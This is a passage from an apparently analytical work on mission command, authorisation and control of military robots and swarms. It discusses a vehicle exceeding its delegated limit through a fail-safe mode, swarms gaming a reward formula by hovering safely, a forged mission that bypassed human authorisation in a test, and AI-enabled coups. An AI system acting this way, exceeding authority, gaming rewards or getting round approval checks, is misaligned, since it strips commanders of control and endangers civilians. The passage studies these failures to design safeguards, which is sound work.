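Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7%, or just over four minutes, so the vehicle sends a message describing it and reporting that the casualty is stable. The message does not get through. The vehicle sends another to say that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead. It is partway round when the commander receives the news and replies, "Detour approved".

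### Delegated authority or enlarged authority

Hepworth and colleagues accept that the vehicle exceeded its limit. They regard this as mission command working properly, because the vehicle served the larger purpose of saving the soldier, as a human subordinate would have done.

The wording of the order makes this harder to judge. Read literally, it required the vehicle only to notify the commander, not to wait for an answer, and the vehicle tried to send a message. But a recommendation normally invites a decision, and the paper treats 5% as the limit of what the vehicle may decide alone. On that reading, the commander had kept the right to approve a long detour, and the vehicle made that decision itself.

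The vehicle was also following a rule that was not in the order. When it loses contact, it enters a fail-safe mode in which it compares its options with the commander's intent and relaxes constraints on its initiative. If the commander knew about this mode and accepted it, then the commander had delegated the right to take the detour whenever the link was down. If only the engineers knew, they had expanded the vehicle's authority without the commander's consent. Hepworth and colleagues mention that the vehicle was certified for such missions, but not what the commander knew about the fail-safe mode. The later approval doesn't show whether the commander had delegated this right, because it came after the vehicle had acted.

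Taking the detour was clearly sensible, because waiting beside the tree for three minutes would have used up the whole allowance without bringing the soldier any closer to surgery. But this case was easy because the delay was short, the casualty was stable and the commander agreed. If the only way round took 40 minutes, or led past a hidden platoon and might draw enemy drones toward it, the fail-safe mode could relax the same limit even though the commander might have wanted the vehicle to turn back.

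The order also leaves open whether the 5% applies to each change or to the whole trip. Together, slowing down and taking the detour add 9–10%. Slowing down is not a change of route, so on a strict reading it could add any amount of time without triggering the 5% rule. If three vehicles carried the casualty in relay and each applied the three-minute allowance separately, the soldier could arrive nine minutes late without any vehicle having to report a delay.

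One more instruction would have removed most of the doubt. The commander could have added, "If you cannot reach me within a minute, you may add up to 10% in total, provided you stay under cover and away from other units." The vehicle would then have taken the detour on delegated authority, under a limit that still applied with the radio dead. (A force could instead let the authority expire when the link is lost, which the next section discusses.)

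### Which principles fit a machine

No robot made this journey, so the story cannot show that machines are fit for mission command. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless use it, along with recent advances in AI, to revise an older and less favourable assessment. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Robert Bunker (2020) found that only two of the US Army's seven principles of mission command fully suit machines. The table gives Bunker's reasons, as summarised in Viher's (2020) review for the Croatian journal *Strategos*, alongside his ratings and those of Hepworth and colleagues.

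| Principle | Fits machines? (2020) | Reason for the 2020 rating | Fits machines? (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Algorithms can do this without emotion | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Possible for logic, but not for morals | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Machines cope only with mathematically well-defined problems | Yes |
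| Mission orders | Yes and no | The same | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | The same | Yes, within bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience | No |

Bunker's first argument is about ability. Computers had beaten people at chess, go and poker, but he expected human ingenuity to win in a setting as complicated as a battlefield. This argument is weaker now that a system such as Fury can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan, a task few mathematicians would call a well-defined problem. His second argument is moral, and better planning software does not answer it. AUSA, the army association that published the paper, quotes his statement that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

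Two of the "yes" ratings from 2026 also look generous. Hepworth and colleagues rate shared understanding as achievable because a machine can hold a working model of the mission. But they concede that researchers have measured only the human's understanding, and that nobody has defined what understanding would mean for the machine. A commander would therefore have no way to test whether the understanding was shared.

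The vehicle estimated the travel time, the chance of detection and the chance of a breakdown for each route, but the commander chose which risk to accept. A machine can calculate a risk and stay below a threshold, but somebody who will answer for the result still has to accept that risk.

### Confidence in place of trust

Both assessments give "no" for mutual trust, which is a problem because mission command depends on it. Australian doctrine treats trust between a commander and subordinates as mutual. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published the same year, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, recommended the seven principles for such weapons because they put people and trust at the centre. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops considered drones riskier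 and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, although those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can gain confidence in a machine by seeing it perform reliably, even if the machine doesn't trust anyone. They think this one-way relationship could be enough for a mission like the evacuation, as long as the machine stays reliable and people continue to oversee it.

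The reply deals with only half of the problem, the subordinate's trust in the commander. A lieutenant who takes a risk needs to trust that the captain will not punish an honest mistake, but a robot has no career to protect. The captain's trust in the lieutenant is harder to replace. It rests partly on character and shared training, so it extends to situations that neither of them has met. Confidence in a machine rests on its record and is justified only in conditions like those it has already met, but a commander most needs a subordinate's initiative in unfamiliar conditions.

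Soldiers may be confident for the wrong reasons, too. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers could easily think it had bonded with the sergeant and treat it like a working dog.

### Deciding before the mission

In an earlier chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) relies less on the machine's judgement in the field. She wants people to make the difficult decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients specify which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

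Devitt is mainly concerned with time. Software that answers a cyberattack may act faster than a person can follow, and an underwater vehicle may do so little for weeks that its operator stops paying attention. A swarm makes too many decisions at once for people to consider each one. Before a mission, people can use simulation to slow down a fast operation or speed up a slow one, so that they can properly consider each decision.

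The commander does this with legal advisers, simulation specialists, decision scientists, and technical and operational experts. Together they decide which missions the directive covers, which conditions should trigger which actions, and what the system must not do. The directive also describes the system's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and the records the system must keep for later review.

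Commanders also have to plan for cases where a robot does nothing. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should help, even if this reveals its own position. If the directive doesn't cover the case, the vessel may sail past, and the commander would be responsible for that too.

The commander who signs the directive must know the machine well and is responsible for the behaviour the directive authorises. A separate entry records which functions the manufacturer designed. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should understand the directive for every system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment.

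All this depends on the commander having had a real choice, the relevant facts and the ability to judge them. Devitt argues that a commander who was given only partial information to suit someone else's agenda could not be morally responsible. An engineer who left the fail-safe mode out of the briefing on the evacuation vehicle might put its commander in that position.

A directive could have settled what the vehicle should do about a blocked track and a dead radio before it left its base. But Devitt admits that medical care directives, though they have helped some patients, have a discouraging record. Much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody planned for. She hopes that machines will be easier, since engineers can restrict them and a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. That is plausible for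 a programmed vehicle, but a learned policy may react to an unlisted situation in a way that nobody authorised, and a policy that learns in the field can move away from the agreement altogether. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

Her method is also in tension with mission command, because she expects orders for machines to list many more options and authorised decision paths than orders for people do. The evacuation commander had a few minutes and could not have assembled a team of experts. A workable compromise would be a standing directive for each type of vehicle, covering lost links and total delays, and a short order on the day that sets the purpose and route.

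### Intent as a formula

To train a policy to follow intent, engineers have to turn the intent into numbers. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, did this for a simulated swarm that had to reach a defended target. At each step, the swarm receives a score:

score = *w*₁ × progress + *w*₂ × survival + *w*₃ × enemy losses + *w*₄ × time + *w*₅ × risk

Progress measures how much closer the drones have come to the target and how many have reached it, with a bonus for completing the mission. Survival is a penalty for drones lost, time is a small penalty for every step, and risk is a penalty for drones within the enemy's lethal range. The five weights represent the commander's intent and add up to 1. A commander who cares mostly about bringing drones home raises *w*₂, which lowers the others.

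Suppose a swarm has three options, with these totals over a whole mission (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Progress | Survival | Enemy losses | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack directly | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Approach cautiously | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

With all five weights at 0.2, the direct attack scores 0.12, the cautious approach 0.04 and staying away −0.08, so the swarm attacks. If the commander raises the weight on survival to 0.6 and sets the other four at 0.1, the scores become −0.14, −0.03 and −0.04, and the swarm approaches cautiously. With survival at 0.8 and the other four at 0.05, the scores are −0.27, −0.065 and −0.02, so the swarm stays away.

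The formula's choice switches from the cautious approach to staying away at a survival weight of about 0.64. A commander who raised the weight from 0.6 to 0.65 might expect slightly more caution, but the swarm would abandon the mission. A human subordinate would probably question an order that made the mission pointless, whereas the formula only produces a different result.

Jiang wanted one policy that could follow any set of weights, so that a commander could change the intent without retraining the swarm. The policy received the weights as an input, and the training software drew a new random set for each practice mission. In the full method, UC-PSRO, both sides also trained against each other's growing collection of policies, much as the dogfighting agents did, and the software cut more and more of the links between drones as training went on.

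The main test put 25 drones against three air-defence sites, three interceptors and two jammers. A mission succeeded if at least 30% of the original drones were at the target at the same time. Jiang trained each learned method five times with different random seeds, and tested it with between none and 75% of the drones' links cut:

- A simple program that steered toward the target and away from threats succeeded every time.
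- A policy trained with one fixed set of weights succeeded in 23–35% of missions.
- The same policy with links cut during training succeeded in 35–62%.
- A policy trained across random sets of weights succeeded in 0–4%, and the full method in 0–1%.

The policies with fixed and random weights trained for the same length of time against the same scripted enemy, so the difference between their results is good evidence that learning many possible intents was the problem. Jiang argues that learning was slow because every adjustment had to suit many conflicting priorities at once. The scores were still rising slowly when training stopped, so a longer run might have succeeded. A repeat of the experiment gave much higher figures for the policy trained with cut links (71–89%), which shows how imprecise results from five runs are, but both methods with random weights stayed at zero.

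Jiang also gave one fully trained swarm four different intents: balanced, survival, speed and destroying the enemy. The swarm behaved almost identically under all of them. Between 78% and 81% of the drones survived, and no mission succeeded. Even when the intent was speed, every mission ran until time ran out. The danger is that a commander who changed the intent from survival to speed would reasonably believe that the swarm was following new orders.

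These simulations used an invented map and ran on one consumer graphics card, so they don't prove that the approach is hopeless. But the simple program's perfect record is a reason for caution. The program lost at most slightly more drones than the learned policies, and a commander could have understood exactly what it would do.

### A good score and a failed mission

In Jiang's first version of the formula, every learned policy failed every mission. The drones had learned to "hover indefinitely at a safe distance". They had no direct information about where the target was, and earned no points for completing the mission. The risk penalty also applied wherever the enemy could detect them, even if it could not hit them, so they lost points for approaching any defended target. In one training run, the drones never completed the mission, but their average score rose from −0.28 in the first hundred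 updates to +0.04 in the last hundred, which on its own would have suggested that training was going well.

Jiang gave the drones the target's direction, rewarded each drone that reached it, and limited the risk penalty to the enemy's lethal range. He also lowered the number of drones that had to be at the target together from half the original swarm to 30%, or from 13 drones to eight. No mission succeeded in a trial with the other changes but the old threshold, while up to 2.6% succeeded with the new one. Jiang acknowledges that the 30% figure was not based on an operational requirement. A commander who needed 13 drones at the target would have received a swarm trained to deliver eight, because an engineer had changed the intended end state.

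The evacuation vehicle could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose engineers train it to save time, stay hidden and avoid bothering the commander, and deduct points for each report. It might learn to replace one 7% detour with two 4% detours, each below the reporting limit, so that the soldier arrives later. If the scoring formula has no term for the casualty's condition, a rough shortcut that saves two minutes would also score better than a smooth, slower route, even if it reopened the wound.

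Engineers can add the missing term once somebody has thought of it, but the weighted sum should include only things that a commander is willing to trade against one another. A weighted penalty for entering houses would still let a robot enter one whenever doing so saved enough time, so an absolute ban belongs in a separate filter like the X-62A's.

Commanders also need a way to find such problems without reading the formula. The vehicle in the story repeated its route and constraints before it left, which showed that the order had arrived correctly. The commander could also have asked what it would do if the track was blocked and the radio dead. The answer would have revealed the fail-safe mode in time to change the order.

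## Proving that an order is legitimate, and refusing one that is not

The evacuation vehicle could repeat its order aloud, but it had no evidence of who had given the order. An enemy who can imitate a commander or replay an old radio message could redirect a robot group, so the robots need a way to check an order before they act on it.

### Five tests of an order

Suppose the village robots are halfway to the bridge when they receive an order to turn back and block the road out of the village. The order is legitimate only if it passes all five of these tests.

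| Test | In the village | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| The order is authentic | It came from the captain's command post, and nobody altered it | Nearly all of this, with a digital signature |
| It is current | It is not a replay of yesterday's order, and the captain has not cancelled it | The time limit, if the robot's clock is right; a cancellation, if the notice arrives |
| Its issuer holds the authority | This captain commands these robots | Whether a signed record lists the captain, but not whether the record is correct |
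| The act is within scope | The captain may order roadblocks, here and today | Place, time and type of task, but not vague limits such as "avoid needless risk" |
| The content is lawful | The roadblock will not trap civilians under fire | A few fixed prohibitions; the rest needs judgement |

An order can pass four of these checks and fail the fifth. Someone with no authority can use a stolen command radio to send orders with valid signatures. A real colonel from another brigade may have no right to direct these robots, and a captain who does have that right can still order a crime.

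To sign an order, the sender's computer combines the message with a secret number, the private key, to produce a code called a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Changing even one word of the message makes the check fail. A recording of an old order still has a valid signature, so each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time.

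### A chain of credentials

Commanders will often direct robots through software called an orchestrator, and the robots then need evidence that it is authorised to give them orders. This evidence can be a credential, a digitally signed record of who granted the authority, to whom, for what and until when.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a scheme for the web, where a person might ask a software agent to buy a plane ticket. One record identifies the person. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The person uses a third, the delegation token, to state what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The booking site checks the records before it lets the agent spend money.

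In a robot group, the captain would be the person, the orchestrator would be the agent, and each robot would do the booking site's job of checking. The robots also need to know that the captain commands them, so this invented example has one more link at the top:

| Credential | Area | Time | Permitted tasks | Can the holder pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion to captain | A sector of 6 × 5 km | Monday to Wednesday | Move, observe, block roads, fire | Yes |
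| Captain to orchestrator | Village and river bank, 2 × 1 km | Tuesday, 06:00–12:00 | Move, observe, block roads | Yes, to robots only |
| Orchestrator to robot 3 | Drainage channel and near bank, 800 × 100 m | Tuesday, 07:00–08:30 | Move, observe | No |

Before the mission, a technician loads the battalion's public key into every robot. When an order arrives, robot 3 works down the chain:

1. It checks the battalion's signature on the captain's credential, which also contains the captain's public key.
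2. With that key it checks the captain's signature on the orchestrator's credential, which contains the orchestrator's public key.
3. With that key it checks the signatures on its own credential and on the order.
4. It checks that every credential is in date and lies inside the one above it.
5. It compares the order with the narrowest credential, its own.

The order to block the road fails at the last step. The orchestrator could fix this by signing a wider credential for robot 3, since the orchestrator's own permissions include roadblocks. It could not do the same for an order to fire, because the captain never passed that permission on to it. Even if an enemy took over the orchestrator and signed an order to fire, robot 3 would reject it at step 4.

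This also helps when language models drop an order's limits as they rewrite it for one another. The captain's limits stay in a signed record that reaches every robot unchanged, however often the order itself is reworded. But the limits have to be ones that ordinary software can test. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to rely on alone, and suggest that a language model translate them into formal rules for the person to review. They concede that reviewers can miss errors in the translation, and that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

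The chain would not have stopped the village decoys if their credentials had covered the square. The captain could add a limit of three lost robots, but the group would also need a shared record of its losses, because a signature cannot be used to track how many have been lost.

### Taking authority back

At 07:50 the captain learns that families are returning to the village, and revokes the orchestrator's credential. The command post broadcasts a signed notice with the credential's serial number. Seven robots receive it and stop accepting the orchestrator's orders. Their own credentials depend on the revoked one, so a single notice covers them all.

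Robot 3 is down in the channel with no signal. Its credential still looks valid, so it can keep following the old order until 08:30, 40 minutes after the captain changed it.

Credentials that expire sooner would reduce this delay. If the orchestrator issued them for ten minutes at a time and kept renewing them, robot 3 would lose its authority by 08:00 at the latest. But an enemy could then halt the whole group by jamming its radios for ten minutes. The right duration depends on whether it is worse for a robot to keep its authority too long or to lose it when it shouldn't. A robot that only watches a bridge can safely have a longer credential than a robot that can fire.

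Ibrahim and Li (2026) make a related objection in *Overlaying Governance*, that the contents of a fixed credential cannot change after it is issued. They instead keep a live record of every delegation, which their software checks before each action. In their example, a user lets an agent view a folder for one hour. The agent loses access when the hour ends, or earlier if somebody removes its session from that part of the organisation. Their system can also limit how many times an agent may pass authority on, or require several people to approve a grant.

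The design assumes that agents can reach a central system. This assumption suits an office better than a battlefield, where a robot whose communications are jammed has to rely on the credentials it is carrying, even though they may be out of date.

A robot's credential should also specify a fallback action that remains permitted after everything else has expired, such as returning along the same route. A ground vehicle can stop when its authority runs out, but a drone that stops flying may fall on somebody.

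### The rights to request, execute, override and audit

Robots will also ask one another for help. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, divide the authority behind each such request into four parts:

- *Request authority* is whether one robot may ask another to do something.
- *Execution authority* is whether the other robot may do it, given its own rules and condition.
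- *Override authority* is whether the request may interrupt the other robot's plans. It can be absent, give the request priority, allow it to displace other work, or apply only in emergencies.
- *Audit authority* is whether the robots must record the exchange, and at what level.

In one test, a delivery robot reaches a locked door and asks another robot to open it. The delivery robot is allowed to ask and the other is allowed to open the door, but neither may override the other's schedule, and they must record what happened. The other robot does not have to comply just because the delivery robot is allowed to ask. A captain's order is different because it would normally come with the right to override.

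Authority does not pass along a chain of requests by default. Suppose a supply robot may ask a scout drone to look at the road, and the scout may ask an armed drone to attack what it finds. If authority passed along automatically, the supply robot could obtain an air strike even though nobody had decided that supply robots may request one. Qin and colleagues therefore require each link to be admissible on its own. The credential chain above fits this rule because every holder needed explicit permission to pass anything on.

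The researchers tested the scheme in a simulation of four indoor robots that carried packages, opened doors and inspected rooms. The table compares it with two alternatives, using 100 runs of each. In one, a central controller made the decisions. In the other, each robot consisted of four separate software agents, for planning, execution, communication and recovery.

| Measure | Qin and colleagues' scheme | Central controller | Four agents per robot |
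|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Decisions traceable to the responsible robot or supervisor | 94% | 69% | 53% |
| Conflicts over authority, per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Actions that went ahead despite failing a policy check, per run | 0.40 | 1.66 | 3.34 |
| Runs that needed the human supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |

The scheme made decisions easier to trace with almost no reduction in completed tasks. But Qin and colleagues built both alternatives themselves, and they acknowledge that the high traceability score follows from the design. They also marked down the central controller for recording itself as the decision-maker when a robot had made the request or commitment, although in an army the central commander often is the responsible person. No messages were lost in the simulation, but a force facing jammers should expect to lose some.

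The 0.40 is the most worrying figure for military use. It means that, even under the best of the three arrangements, 40 actions per 100 runs went ahead after failing a check. That rate might be tolerable when the error is opening a door too early, but not when it is firing a weapon.

Qin and colleagues warn that their scheme may be counterproductive in military operations, where a commander may deliberately override the robots to coordinate a manoeuvre. They could loosen the checks to allow this, but they say that would effectively disable the safeguards. The four-part division is still useful without the rest of the scheme. An armed force could give its commanders a strong right to override and its robots almost none, and still require both to leave a record.

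### Revoking permission during an attack

Under Qin and colleagues' rules, a revocation takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way. This makes sense indoors, because a robot that let go of a heavy door halfway might hurt someone.

A weapon needs a different rule. Suppose an attack drone takes 20 seconds to dive on a truck, and a bus pulls up beside the truck five seconds into the dive. The operator revokes the permission at once, but the drone has already accepted the request and completes the dive 15 seconds later. If the action were instead to patrol a road for two hours and attack any military vehicle on it, the revocation might not take effect until the patrol was over.

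The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A drone should therefore obey a revocation even in the middle of a dive, if it can still turn away, and steer toward ground that the operator has marked as empty. Past some point in the dive it can no longer turn away, just as a soldier cannot recall a bullet. Designers can measure that point and tell the operator, who might otherwise approve a strike thinking there was still time to call it off.

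### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework that ties machine permissions to a named person. In this framework, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an armed force would register each AI system and attach signed legal documents that set its limits as rules a computer can apply. A component called the legal interlock would check each act against these rules before the system carries it out, and would allow the act, refuse it or refer it to an identified commander.

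The defence part builds on Australian policy, which requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions, outcomes and decisions of each AI-enabled function. The policy does not allow accountability to be transferred to a technology. In the proposed architecture, a signed document attached to the system's registration names this officer and sets out the authority the officer has delegated. Replacing the officer requires a signed amendment. Credentials become narrower further down the chain, but the officer at the top remains on record.

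This would have settled part of the argument about the village decoys, because an investigator could look up who was accountable for the robots. But a signature is poor evidence that the officer knew how the robots might behave.

The mission plan is a signed document too. A planner writes it in the normal format of a military order and pairs paragraphs with exact rules. For example, a paragraph might require a drone to stay south of a ridge, and the paired rule would reject any waypoint north of a given line and notify the operator. When an officer approves the plan in the usual way, the approval also puts the rules into force and records that officer as having set the mission's scope. If a rule and its paragraph differ, the drone follows the rule, so the approving officer has to understand both.

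Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where the radio link is likely to drop. A dedicated chip inside the drone runs four of the plan's rules and checks every manoeuvre, with or without a link. If headquarters revokes the mission while the drone is out of contact, the drone receives the revocation when the link returns and then stops acting under the plan. Until then, it may act only within the limits the plan set in advance.

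The evacuation vehicle's fail-safe mode, by contrast, relaxed its limits when the link failed. Under the architecture, the vehicle could have taken the detour only if the signed plan had allowed extra time for a lost link. Otherwise it would have had to stop beside the fallen tree with a wounded soldier on board. Qin and colleagues also take the stricter side, since in their scheme a failure creates no new authority.

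The strict rule is right for weapons, because if an armed robot gained freedom when its radio failed, jamming could endanger everyone nearby. In a rescue, the same rule can leave a casualty stranded. A plan could end the authority to use force soon after the link drops but still allow the vehicle to bring a casualty home.

The architecture also covers machines that learn. A system's registration records the state of its model, and an unauthorised learning update can trigger revocation. Blycha and colleagues connect this to the legal review that states must give a new weapon, which may need repeating if the weapon's behaviour changes. A robot whose policy changed during a mission could therefore lose its authority after the first update, unless somebody had authorised such changes beforehand. This would severely restrict a group meant to adapt within hours, but it would stop the group from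 fighting under permission that an officer gave for a different policy.

This is still a design. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

### Swarms that wait for a human authorisation

A Petri net, an older method of modelling processes, can make human approval a required step in a swarm's software. It is a diagram in which tokens collect at certain points, and each step happens only when all the tokens it needs are there. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) uses one called TB-CSPN (Topic-Based Communication Space Petri Net) to defend a coast against drones.

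Each token is a short data record with an expiry time. If radar and a radio detector both report a possible drone within a few seconds of each other, the software creates a token for a candidate target. A camera sighting turns the candidate into a confirmed threat. Before the software can create a mission, it also needs an authorisation token from a human supervisor for that particular target. If the supervisor declines, perhaps because the rules of engagement forbid an interception, the threat stays on record but the software does not send a drone.

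In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation with two drones, one ground vehicle and an intruder flying in from the sea. All 20 normal runs produced a mission, on average 12.2 seconds after a sensor first detected the intruder. They also did 20 runs with contradictory evidence, 20 with a delayed camera report and 20 with authorisation denied, and none of these produced a mission. In the runs without authorisation, the software confirmed the threat 43 times on average and still did not act.

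Twenty runs are few for a safeguard on the use of force. By the usual statistics, zero failures in 20 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%. The result is more convincing than that figure suggests because the software has an explicit rule that blocks the step, but the rule works only if no mission can bypass it.

Borghoff and colleagues bypassed the supervisor by sending a forged mission straight to the program that assigns the vehicles. Nothing on the network checked who had written the message, so the program accepted it every time and sent a drone toward a building. A separate safety system stopped the drone before it hit. The software enforced scope and approval but did not test authenticity. A signature on each mission would close that gap.

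Where the check happens matters just as much. In another test, the program steering a drone had been tampered with and ignored the safety system's veto. The drone hit the building in all ten runs, but never did when a separate gate between that program and the autopilot enforced the veto. Likewise, a robot's learned policy should not check credentials, since training or an attacker could change how it responds to them.

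Expiry times depend on a working clock. When the team froze the safety system's clock at a plausible time, the system kept relying on sensors that had stopped reporting. A robot with a frozen clock could accept an expired credential for the same reason.

The simulated supervisor was a program that answered after a set delay. With a delay of up to ten seconds, every run produced a mission. With a 20-second delay, none did, because the camera had lost the intruder and the evidence had expired after about 18.5 seconds. The expiry prevents an attack based on old information, but it also means the engineer who chose the expiry time decided how long a person has to think. The experiment cannot show whether anyone would make a good decision in 18 seconds.

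An authorisation in this system lasts 15 seconds, and the software can release further missions against the same target during that time. An early version sent both drones after one intruder, and they collided. The team fixed this by assigning each target only once. For a weapon, the authorisation itself should state how many attacks it covers.

### Orders that are plainly unlawful

The checks described so far would let through a criminal order if it came from the right commander, was properly signed and was within scope. In a human force, the last protection against such an order is the subordinate's refusal. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, state that every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. The word "manifestly" makes the duty narrow, because soldiers are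 to presume that an order is lawful unless its illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person, as with an order to shoot prisoners. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

In October 1956, Israeli border police received an order to shoot people who broke a new curfew. At the village of Kafr Qasim they killed nearly 50 people, most of them coming home from work and unaware of the curfew. Officers at other villages had the same order but let people through. An Israeli military court later compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it.

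Human judgement varies, and in the Kafr Qasim case this saved lives because some officers disobeyed the order. Robots that all carried one policy would probably have done the same thing in every village. Nobody would have died if the policy had recognised the order as unlawful, but otherwise the robots would have obeyed it everywhere.

Software can enforce some prohibitions exactly. It can keep a weapon from firing inside the mapped boundary of a hospital, or from accepting "prisoners" as a type of target. But an order to attack everyone in a building may be lawful or a massacre, depending on who is inside and what they are doing. The software would have to determine those facts before it could apply the law.

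In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers go beyond fixed lists and design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, refusing when the person they serve tells them to break one. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and will commit crimes on request. They argue that the law could place duties on AI agents without treating them as legal persons. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where AI agents may replace officials who would have refused to take part in abuses.

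A learned ability to recognise illegal orders would handle cases missing from any fixed list of prohibitions, but it would make mistakes that are hard to predict. A military robot should therefore have it in addition to fixed prohibitions. An unlawful plan can also be hard to recognise once it is split into separate orders. An orchestrator with a plan to fire on a crowd might tell one robot to close a street, another to watch a square and a third to wait at a corner, and each order is harmless by itself. Somebody or something that can see the whole plan therefore has to check that it is lawful before the orchestrator divides it.

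### When two people claim command

The test of authority assumes that someone reliable keeps the list of commanders. A president who has lost an election might refuse to leave and order the army's robots to surround parliament. The president's signing key would still work, and the winner would not have one yet. The robots could verify the signature on the order, but that would not establish who was entitled to give it.

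In August 1991, Soviet officials who had seized power in Moscow wanted the Russian republic's parliament building taken by force. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. A leader with enough obedient military robots would need far fewer people.

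Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, in which a developer secretly trains a system to serve a particular person. A credential check in a separate component would help here, because an order from that person would have no valid signature. It would not help against a leader who controls the keys. A well-designed chain of credentials might even help such a leader, because plotters have to win over human battalions one at a time, while whoever holds the key at the top of the chain could direct every robot below it.

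One remedy is to spread control, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. Ibrahim and Li's software can require several people to approve a delegation. Blycha and colleagues' architecture lets a military require several officers to approve certain kinds of attack, each through a separately run interlock, so that a single compromised component cannot authorise force.

Suppose the robots accept an order only if two of three officials sign it. If each official has a 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least two join is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single official. The arrangement can also be more dependable in an emergency, because if each official is out of reach 10% of the time, at least two are available 97.2% of the time. Both results depend on the three acting independently. Three generals whom the same president appointed last month might all join the plot, so at least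 one signature should come from an institution that the president cannot easily replace, such as a court or parliament. Waiting for that signature would take far too long for each shot on a battlefield, but it is reasonable before sending robots into the country's own capital.

### The case against machines that may refuse

Many officers would find a robot that can refuse an order more alarming than one that cannot. A commander who plans an attack around 50 robots needs to know that all 50 will move. An enemy could exploit the refusals by painting hospital signs on an ammunition depot, or by faking satellite signals so that the robots register their position as inside a forbidden area. If a private company trained the robots to refuse orders, its engineers would have a veto over the decisions of an elected government.

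The problem is worse because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the robots refuse 99% of unlawful orders but also, by mistake, 1% of lawful ones. They would then refuse about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one. Soldiers would soon learn to ignore the refusals or ask for a way to switch them off. If the robots checked only orders to use force against people, and 200 of the 10,000 were of this kind, they would refuse only about two lawful orders by mistake.

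A robot that has learned to judge orders wrongly might refuse a lawful order to stop, and observers could mistake this for a principled refusal. A robot's right to refuse should therefore never cover orders from a verified commander to halt, disarm or return to base.

These objections are good reasons to keep refusal narrow, but not to leave it out. An army already accepts some risk to command when it tells its soldiers to disobey criminal orders, and a robot's refusal can be much more limited than a soldier's. The robot would decline to act, record why, and report to both the person who gave the order and a legal officer or second commander. It would not resist, warn the other side or choose a different leader. The legal officer or second commander could then confirm a lawful order within a minute or two and would share responsibility for it. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles would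 need an exception, because the missile would arrive before either could answer.

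## US Directive 3000.09 and the law of responsible command

A signed order can show that a captain may direct a group of armed robots, but someone must first decide that the group is fit to carry weapons. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs that decision. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

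The 2023 version mostly clarified the older policy, according to Lawfare. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive sets conditions and names the officials who must approve a weapon.

### What the 2023 text requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. By this test, a drone that Fury sends to destroy one particular blue truck is semi-autonomous. The same drone with the same software is an autonomous weapon if its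 order is to find and destroy any truck that supplies the enemy.

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not have applied to the village robots, whatever they had learned. From here on, we assume that the eight robots carry machine guns and can choose their own targets.

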